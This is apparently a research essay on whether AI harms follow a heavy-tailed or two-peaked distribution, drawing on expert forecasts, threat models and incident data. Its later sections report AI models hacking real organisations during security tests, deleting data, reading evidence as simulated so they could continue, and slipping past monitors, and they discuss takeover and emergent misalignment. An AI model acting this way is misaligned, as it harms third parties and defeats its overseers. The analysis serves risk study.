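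This view implies that harm grows with deployment, without a jump at some level of capability. The harm could still be large, but people would see moderate failures and have time to respond to them, much as the lockdown in the Piedmont simulation turned some large epidemics into mid-sized ones.

But the bottlenecks mostly slow down people who need someone else's cooperation. A hospital needs regulators' approval before it lets an AI system treat patients, but a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped control would not wait for it. The bottlenecks might also disappear. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI wouldn't eventually do everything people can do. If AI could also manage organisations and do physical work, human slowness would limit it much less.

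Narayanan accepts a related limit in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI systems improving AI. He and his colleagues are testing for this, and in their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. That is evidence against fully automated AI research in 2026, but it doesn't rule out a discontinuity later.

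Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Someone who gives weight to both views should therefore expect harms of many sizes if AI is a normal technology, and possibly a second cluster of harms if it isn't.

### Lovre's case against two peaks

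In a short essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, Lovre discusses the distribution of future value. Lovre expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties, including individual people, and disputes the story in which an incredibly powerful AI arrives and the future is close to utopia if people have aligned it and worthless if they haven't. Lovre gives four main reasons for expecting a compromise.

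The first reason is that progress is gradual. Weaker AI systems will have changed the world before any system could permanently disempower humanity, and Lovre expects those changes to make the world more resilient on balance. The second reason is that abilities are uneven, so AI systems could be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else. Both reasons make it less likely that one system suddenly gains a decisive advantage. However, several systems with different strengths could still displace people together, and the gaps in their abilities could close.

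Lovre also thinks alignment may be relatively easy, but that humanity probably won't use it to pursue extremely ambitious goals. One such goal is coherent extrapolated volition, which roughly means doing what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Easy alignment alone would only move probability from the bad peak to the good one. A lack of ambition could put some futures between the two peaks, because people might keep control and still achieve only part of what was possible.

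The last reason is that trading with AI systems may be easier than people often think. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so people might keep a share of the future without winning a conflict. But the gains could be too small to live on if AI systems produced nearly everything more cheaply, and stronger systems could take what people owned instead of buying it. The trade Lovre has in mind therefore requires AI systems that respect people's property or value something only people can provide.

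In what Lovre calls a "quick and dirty" list, Lovre identifies several places where the two-peaked story could fail, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

### The path and the final state

Some of these arguments are about how harm develops, and others are about the final outcome. Harm can develop gradually and still end in one of two states, as in the example of the society that took 54 years to lose most of its influence.

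| Argument | Path or final state? | What would leave harm in the middle? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Final state, measured in deaths | Attacks that stop short of killing everyone |
| Accidents | Final state, measured in deaths | Failures that spread widely before people contain them |
| Accumulating harms | Path | Survivors who can rebuild after a collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Path | Resistance that preserves a partial share of influence |
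| AI as a normal technology | Path | Responses that limit failures but don't prevent them |
| Gradual progress and uneven abilities | Path | No system or group ever gaining a decisive lead |
| Trade, compromise and modest ambitions | Final state, measured in future value | Agreements that last, or potential that people never use |

A slow path still gives people more chances to notice a problem and correct it, which could shift probability from near-total loss to little harm. That would shrink the second peak without making intermediate harm more likely.

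Evidence about final states is strongest for deaths, because epidemics and wars have killed anywhere from thousands to many millions of people. It is therefore reasonable to expect a heavy tail for the AI harm that comes through epidemics and wars. We can learn little from history about lost future value, since most disasters that people recover from count as small losses. Losses on that scale would form a continuum only if people could permanently keep part of the future, or keep control of it and waste much of its potential.

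## What shape do expert forecasts imply?

Researchers can learn what shape forecasters have in mind only by asking them for the probability of harm at several sizes. Most surveys of AI risk cover one size, often extinction, which gives a single point on the exceedance curve. A few studies cover two or more. In these, experts expect harms of many sizes over the next few years, and some forecasters also think an AI disaster large enough to kill a tenth of humanity would quite likely kill nearly everyone. None of the studies covers enough sizes, on one scale and with the same people, to distinguish a heavy-tailed distribution from a bimodal one.

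### Five levels of harm

The most detailed answers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of its 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three. The experts chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

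For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The thresholds for deaths and financial losses are the easiest to compare with other forecasts.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
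| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. With cost-effective safeguards, that figure fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

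Saeri and colleagues report that the experts gave substantial probability both to catastrophic harm and to the middle of the scale. The published averages support this. Mean severity, the average level weighted by probability, was 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. It would have been 1.86 if the panel had expected only negligible or catastrophic harm, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm.

A mean that high requires a lot of probability in the middle. Let q be the combined probability of substantial and severe harm. The smallest possible q occurs if all of it is at level 4 and everything below the middle is at level 2. Then

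$$5(0.215) + 4q + 2(0.785 - q) = 3.49$$

and q is 0.42. The same calculation works for the other four risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk, without new safeguards | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Minimum chance of substantial or severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 42% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 46% |
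| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 50% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 53% |

On the panel's scale, the average forecast is not split between negligible and catastrophic harm. But the middle of that scale is far below the middle of the range from no deaths to extinction. The fifth level covers everything from one million deaths, about 0.01% of humanity, to extinction. Levin's low cluster extends to 1% of humanity, so it would contain the first four levels and part of the fifth. An expert who thought that a disaster would kill either two million people or everyone could not have expressed that forecast on this scale.

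Measuring harm in both money and deaths causes a further problem. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the study's charts, experts were to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody therefore counts as catastrophic, although the loss is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. One panellist complained that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the harm would be catastrophic by this definition, even in a future that was going well overall. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

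The five-year horizon also favours a smooth distribution. One expert, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, expected the next five years to bring many narrow systems whose failures would do smaller-scale economic and social damage, so the forecast was less polarised than it would have been for a single superintelligence that might be either aligned or catastrophic. Someone could reasonably forecast a smooth distribution for 2030 and a bimodal one for 2100.

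At least one panellist held a bimodal forecast for 2030. Asked about harm to AI systems themselves, this expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk. In the remaining cases, the expert thought developers might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming has.

### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

A second survey covers a much wider range of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

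The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

The experts also answered a question about a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies. They answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

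| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two points on an exceedance curve are enough to calculate a local tail exponent, which measures how steeply the curve falls between them. If the chance of at least x₁ deaths is P₁ and the chance of at least x₂ is P₂, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(P_1/P_2)}{\ln(x_2/x_1)}$$

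The experts give a 62% probability of 50 deaths by 2050. For 800 million deaths, 16 million times as many, the probability falls to 1% with slow progress or 5% with rapid progress. The implied power-law exponents are 0.25 and 0.15, respectively, both lower than the estimates from past wars and epidemics.

The LEAP answers are compatible with either a heavy-tailed or a bimodal distribution, even though such low exponents might suggest a very heavy tail. The exponents are averages over seven powers of ten, and the curve could have almost any shape between the endpoints. For example, between 800 and 800 million deaths, the invented heavy-tailed distribution in the opening section has an average exponent of 0.20, and the bimodal one has an average of 0.22.

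Asking experts how likely an AI disaster is to kill at least a million people by 2050 would help to separate the two shapes. If progress is rapid and the curve is a straight power law between the two points, that chance is about 14%. If there is a wide gap below 800 million deaths, it is only a little above 5%.

The 62% is also an uncertain starting point. It isn't tied to either scenario, and someone who expected rapid progress would probably give a higher figure. It includes events that qualify only because of their cost, as many cyberattacks would. If the chance of an event with at least 50 *deaths* were 30%, for example, the exponent for rapid progress would fall from 0.15 to 0.11.

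The forecasters' reasons are more informative about the top of the curve. Some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. That would make the curve fall more steeply. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, which would weaken this protection.

### Why the two surveys don't join up

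The Delphi study may not be a reliable way to fill in the middle of the LEAP curve. Its panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths. LEAP's experts gave 0.08% or 1% for 800 million deaths by the same year. Combining these figures would give exponents of 0.84 and 0.46 respectively, both too steep for a gap between the two death tolls.

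But the two surveys contradict each other where they overlap. LEAP's forecasters thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by 2031 (a quarter of 62%). The Delphi panel thus gave a higher probability to a single risk causing at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage than LEAP's experts gave to any risk causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

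Some of the difference comes from the questions. LEAP's question was about one event, while the Delphi experts estimated the harm from each risk over five years, which could build up from thousands of frauds or lost jobs. The Delphi scale also includes harms such as a global loss of privacy. Differences between the respondents probably explain some of the gap too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that the experts in their study rated only the areas they worked on. The 21.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people, which is the number needed for the curve.

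### Does an AI catastrophe stop short of extinction?

Older forecasts cover the top of the curve, with both thresholds measured in deaths. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters estimate the chance that various dangers will cause a global catastrophe before 2100. They also estimate the chance that such a catastrophe will go on to reduce the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

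The next table gives the site's forecasts from September 2023, which weight each forecaster by track record. The exponents come from putting the two probabilities into the formula above and are not part of the forecasts.

| Cause | At least 10% die | At least 95% die | Chance that a catastrophe reaches 95% | Local exponent, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% | 1.4 |
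| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% | 1.7 |

For AI, the exponent is ln(6.16/3.39) / ln(95/10) = 0.60/2.25 = 0.27. This is just below the threshold of about 0.3, under which the probability at the cap is greater than the probability in the tenfold range beneath it. These forecasters thought near-extinction was more likely than a catastrophe that killed between 10% and 95% of people. For the other two causes, they thought nearly every catastrophe would stop well short of near-extinction.

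A plausible explanation is that killing the last survivors is much harder than killing the first billion people. A pathogen runs out of people to infect, and a nuclear war ends when the missiles or the governments are gone. People on remote islands would have a good chance of surviving either, but a hostile AI could keep looking for them. The forecasts for pathogens and nuclear war are in fact steeper than the historical record of epidemics and wars, where exponents are between about 0.3 and 0.6, but the recorded events were far too small for this difficulty to arise.

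Metaculus forecasters have raised their estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the shape of the distribution hasn't changed much. In June 2022, they gave a 3.06% chance of a 10% loss and a 1.56% chance of a 95% loss. Both figures roughly doubled over the next 15 months, which included the release of ChatGPT, but the exponent only fell from 0.30 to 0.27.

Metaculus also has a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. As of March 2025, its 241 forecasters put the chance at 45%, with a displayed range of 13% to 86%. The central figure gives an exponent of 0.35, while 13% gives 0.91 and 86% gives 0.07. Forecasters therefore disagree seriously about the shape of the distribution, which the central figure alone doesn't show. Someone at 13% expects most AI catastrophes to leave at least hundreds of millions of people alive, while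 someone at 86% expects few to do so.

Superforecasters expected probability to fall more steeply as the death toll rises. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other over several months. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. These forecasts imply an exponent of 0.75, with about 18% of AI catastrophes ending in extinction. Metaculus forecasters expected 55% to reach a 95% loss.

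Part of this difference comes from the thresholds. A disaster that left 300 million people alive would pass the 95% threshold but would not be an extinction. The rest is a real disagreement. Forecasters in the tournament who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to hunt down millions of people in remote places. This is the same dispute as the one over Greenblatt's estimate.

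Even so, the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 but only about a tenth of AI's chance of causing extinction, giving a nuclear exponent near 2. Both groups' forecasts therefore imply a much flatter curve for AI than for nuclear war near the cap.

The superforecasters' curve for AI also becomes flatter with time. For 2030, they gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, which makes the exponent 2. For 2100, the exponent is 0.75. This is reasonable if only a very capable AI system could kill everyone but a much less capable one could contribute to a war or a pandemic. It also suggests that people disagree about the shape partly because they disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters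 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI reaches roughly human-level generality by 2070.

The tournament is now old evidence. Its forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

### Carlsmith's trillion-dollar step

In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith estimates the chance of each step towards an existential catastrophe by 2070, given that the earlier steps have happened. He considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to gain power over people.

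| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
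| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The fourth and fifth steps bear on the shape of the distribution, though people usually quote the total. He gave a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to total disempowerment. In the other 60% of cases, people would suffer one of the most expensive disasters in history but keep control, perhaps because the damage alarmed them into acting.

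Suppose that permanent disempowerment counts as the loss of everything the world owns, which is worth very roughly $500 trillion. The loss then grows 500-fold while the probability falls by a factor of 2.5, which gives an exponent of 0.15. If the world's wealth were $100 trillion, the exponent would be 0.20. Carlsmith's curve is therefore about as flat as LEAP's curve for rapid progress, even though he considered partial disasters the more likely result.

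The estimate doesn't show where in that 500-fold range the partial disasters would fall. The distribution would have a gap above $5 trillion if nearly all of them did between $1 trillion and $5 trillion of damage, and a heavy tail if they were spread evenly over the range.

Critics often object that people avoid giving any step in such a chain a probability close to 100%, so multiplying many steps makes the total too small. Setting the first four probabilities too low would reduce the estimated chance of disasters of any size, but would not change the shape of the distribution above $1 trillion. Only the 40% in the fifth step affects that shape, and it is a judgement about how people would respond to a kind of disaster they have never faced.

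### How averaging changes the shape

All the group forecasts above combine many people's answers, and the combined forecast can have a different shape from every individual forecast. Like the mixtures described earlier, it can have two peaks even if each individual forecast has only one.

Averaging forecasts can also hide their peaks. Suppose five forecasters each give a 90% chance that AI disasters kill fewer than 1,000 people. Each puts the other 10% on a single larger death toll, but they choose different ones: 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million. Each forecast is bimodal. The average gives 2% to each of the five tolls, so the probability of reaching a given toll declines gradually, from 10% for 10,000 deaths to 2% for 100 million, like a heavy tail.

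In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues report that most experts' average severity was close to "substantial", but that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The smooth averages might come from experts who each spread their probability evenly across the severity levels, or from a mix of some who put nearly all of it in the middle and others who split it between the bottom and the top. The researchers have published their data, so someone could sort the experts by the shape of their answers. A simple first step would be to count those who gave more probability to catastrophic harm than to severe harm.

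Medians have a different fault, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Consider three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | At least 10% die | Extinction | Exponent, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| B | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Median of each column | 5% | 0.9% | 0.75 (calculated from the medians) |

The medians imply an exponent of 0.75, the same as for the tournament's superforecasters, although nobody in the table holds a view close to it. To find the typical shape, a researcher should first calculate an exponent for each forecaster and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in LEAP when it calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI.

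Another problem with Metaculus is that different people can answer each question in the series. The two separate forecasts together imply 55%, which is fairly close to the 45% from the direct question, given that the figures are 18 months apart and come from different groups.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes, but if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. One Metaculus user pointed out, partly as a joke, that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest probability allowed, because the forecaster wins points if it doesn't happen and no one will care about points if it does. Anyone who followed this advice would submit a forecast in which probability drops more steeply at the highest levels of harm than they believe it does.

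The tournament's organisers tried to get round this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. That gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it can't correct an error they all share. They may also have shared a starting point, because the background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In surveys of the public for the same project, the median chance of extinction was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used different examples and asked for odds instead of a percentage. Even the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction fell from 0.38% to 0.225% between the tournament and the follow-up survey. Using 0.225% would raise their exponent from 0.75 to 0.98.

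The lower part of the curve is easier to check, because the Delphi forecasts end in September 2030 and researchers can then count how many risks caused severe harm. Accurate forecasts at that level would be some reason to trust the same experts about larger disasters. But as in Watts's dense network, a good record with small failures may not predict performance on the largest one.

### Two camps of experts

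Some of the disagreement among experts follows a pattern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they knew more about AI safety research. Respondents also rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.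 Safety researchers averaged 1.6 and people in industry averaged 3.6.

The camps are less separate than their labels suggest. The standard deviation of the answers to a statement would have been 2 if half of the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.4 if they had spread evenly over the five options. For the survey's nine statements, it was between 1.0 and 1.3, so many people evidently gave answers near the middle. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey is also weak evidence of how large each camp is, because it had a 10% response rate and included only about ten safety researchers.

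The two views suggest different distributions of harm, since the argument that people get no second try applies only to systems they can't switch off. But Field did not ask either camp how large a disaster they expected. Someone in the second camp could still think, like Carlsmith, that people would stop most attempts to seize power after a trillion dollars of damage.

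## What do incidents and model tests show about extreme harm?

AI systems have so far caused many small harms but no disaster of the size that forecasters worry about. Either a heavy-tailed or a bimodal distribution could easily have produced that record. Incident data and laboratory tests give some information about whether failures are growing and whether they tend to happen separately or together, but this is only weak evidence about the distribution's shape.

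### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from news coverage and volunteers. For each incident in the database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm, from 0 to 5. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct harm, secondary harm and harm that the rater infers from the description.

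Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a copy of the tracker from 10 June 2026 that holds 1,498 incidents across seven subject categories. Malicious use accounts for 567 incidents, and failures or limitations of AI systems for 314. Most incidents have a low rating on any one kind of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

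The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 by some unknown amount. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, defend this kind of scale by arguing that precise figures for harm are often arbitrary or missing. They cite earlier work that found the AI Incident Database's curators often rated the same incident differently because they had incomplete information.

### Harm "concentrated" at the lowest level

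Giudici and colleagues report that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms are the most concentrated. In a study of heavy tails, that would normally mean a few very severe incidents cause most of the harm. Economists measure concentration with a Lorenz curve, which shows what share of a total belongs to the smallest cases, and with the Gini index, which summarises the curve in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several measurements at once, here the three ratings.

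But Giudici and colleagues apply these tools to the *number of incidents at each severity level*. A high index therefore means that incidents are concentrated at one level, which can be the lowest. Environmental harm has an index of 0.4612, close to the 0.4619 that the formula would give if every incident had the same rating on all three measures. Environmental harm also has the lowest severity scores of the ten kinds of harm, so the shared rating must be 1. Nearly all 1,498 incidents have that rating, including frauds and chatbot errors with no obvious environmental effect, so a 1 evidently means little or no harm.

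The study's second index ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of their direct severity scores. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't indicate greater severity, but they suggest it could help identify priorities for prevention. On the shape of the distribution, the study confirms that most recorded harms are minor but doesn't show how much of the total harm comes from the worst ones.

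We cannot calculate a tail exponent (α) from ordinal ratings either. About 330 incidents have a direct financial rating of 2 or more, and ten have a rating of 5, so the count falls by a factor of 33 between those levels. To calculate α, we also need to know how much larger losses are at level 5 than at level 2. If level 5 starts at ten times the loss of level 2, α is 1.5. If it starts at 1,000 times the loss, α is 0.51, and at a million times it is 0.25. The same ratings are therefore compatible with either a fairly thin tail or an extremely heavy one. The scale also stops at 5, so it could not distinguish a very large disaster from the end of the world.

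### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says that incidents are becoming rarer relative to how much people use AI, while the largest losses are growing.

The first claim is based on two indices, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to about 20% of its 2023 level.

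The ratio still fell when Trout and colleagues left out any single data series, ending between 11% and 31%. It also fell in all but one of the versions that left out two series, whether from the same index or one from each. The exception was partly due to missing data for 2023.

It is less clear what the ratio measures. The indices have only three yearly points, and the incident index mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented. News organisations may also report fewer AI failures as they become routine, which would reduce the ratio even if AI were no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting is the larger bias in the database. In their only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions relative to messages fell by about 12%. A decline is plausible,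 but the 80% figure is very uncertain.

The evidence for growing losses is weaker, because it consists of selected cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful death suits that Trout and colleagues think could settle for millions each. Most of these cases are allegations, and nobody has assembled the losses into a dataset. Any apparent growth also depends on the starting point. The MIT tracker includes a 2018 incident that harmed an aeroplane's passengers and crew and was rated 4 for direct physical harm, although it predates the language models that the report is about.

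Even if the largest losses are growing, the tail needn't be getting heavier. With more incidents, the worst one is likely to be worse. If losses follow a power law, the typical largest loss among N incidents grows as

$$N^{1/\alpha}$$

If the number of incidents rises 3.77-fold, as the index did, the largest loss typically grows about 3.8-fold when α is 1 and 14-fold when α is 0.5, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Researchers would need the sizes of many losses in each year to show that the tail has become heavier.

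### Break-ins during security tests

Several incidents in 2026 did little damage but could have done much more. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth case. One model had released harmful software that outside computers installed, and another had copied and deleted a real company's data.

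Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying their surroundings were simulated. The September assessment was harsher, concluding that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, work with other AI systems or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. It judged the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment.

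People who think harm is heavy-tailed would expect events like these before any disaster, with familiar faults having larger consequences as companies give AI systems longer tasks. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which also fits Barak's prediction that failures will grow with the length of tasks. Luck affected the damage too. One model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. If small details can determine whether the same fault stops early or continues, that fault can produce harms of many sizes.

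These events are compatible with a bimodal distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns systems that see a realistic chance of taking over, and nothing suggests that these models saw one. On their view, these failures belong in the lower-harm cluster. The models' open recklessness counts slightly against the idea that dangerous systems will behave perfectly until they can take over, but reckless and patient models could both exist. The cases are near misses for a costly cyber disaster, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction.

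The incidents are also hard to turn into a general failure rate, because the rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is about 5,000 times as often. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

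Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. One set of monitors would also have missed the most serious case, because the model's stated reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Clean test results are therefore weak evidence that a model has no severe faults.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A company might test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully. This probability can be well above zero even if the model almost always refuses.

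They then looked at how the riskiest request gets worse as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful response that only one request in n exceeds. In their model,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for constants C and k, which they fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. As an invented example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The power of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4, a fall of a third. Two more falls of a third give 1.8, so Q is about 1 in 60 for n = 100,000. A behaviour that testers would almost never see could then appear regularly after release.

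Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider set of tests, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, reports similar success after dividing 7,725 requests into two groups and using the smaller group to forecast the worst risks in the larger one.

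These results slightly favour a smooth tail. In the tested range, the most dangerous requests continue the pattern of the less dangerous ones, with no sign of a dragon king. But both methods assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. A system that behaved differently once it had real power would break that assumption, and the single-try argument is about this possibility. The forecasts also cover only how often a model does something harmful, not how much damage follows.

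### Do long tasks produce random errors or consistent ones?

A dangerous AI could fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing unpredictable things that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

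Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The error is all bias if the model always chooses the same wrong answer, and all variance if its answers scatter widely but are correct on average.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as random or more so. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

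This is some evidence against a cluster of near-total losses caused by AI systems working steadily towards takeover, but it doesn't directly support a heavy tail. Suppose 10,000 copies of a system each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about 100 fail each day, and the number almost always stays between 70 and 130. That distribution is thin-tailed. If a shared fault makes all the copies fail together, all 10,000 fail on 1% of days and none fail on the other days. The average is the same, but the distribution is bimodal. Random errors produce a heavy tail only if something else makes the damage vary widely, such as how much each copy controls or how far its mistakes spread.

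The result also concerns the *share* of error that is random, so the consistent errors could stay dangerous even as random errors increased. Developers can reduce random errors by combining several attempts, as Hägele and colleagues found, but the consistent errors would remain.

When Anthropic recreated the most serious of the break-ins as a simulation, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If the correct behaviour is never to take that action and the error is squared, the random share of the error is one minus the failure rate, or about 20% for the original model and 70% for the newer ones. So a model can still fail fairly consistently on a long task, at least if it has a strong tendency towards that failure.

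### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Shared faults matter more if one mistake in training can affect everything a model does. In the experiment that started this line of research, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some that advocated wiping out humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappears if the training presents the same code as material for a security course, so what the examples imply about the writer's intent seems to matter.

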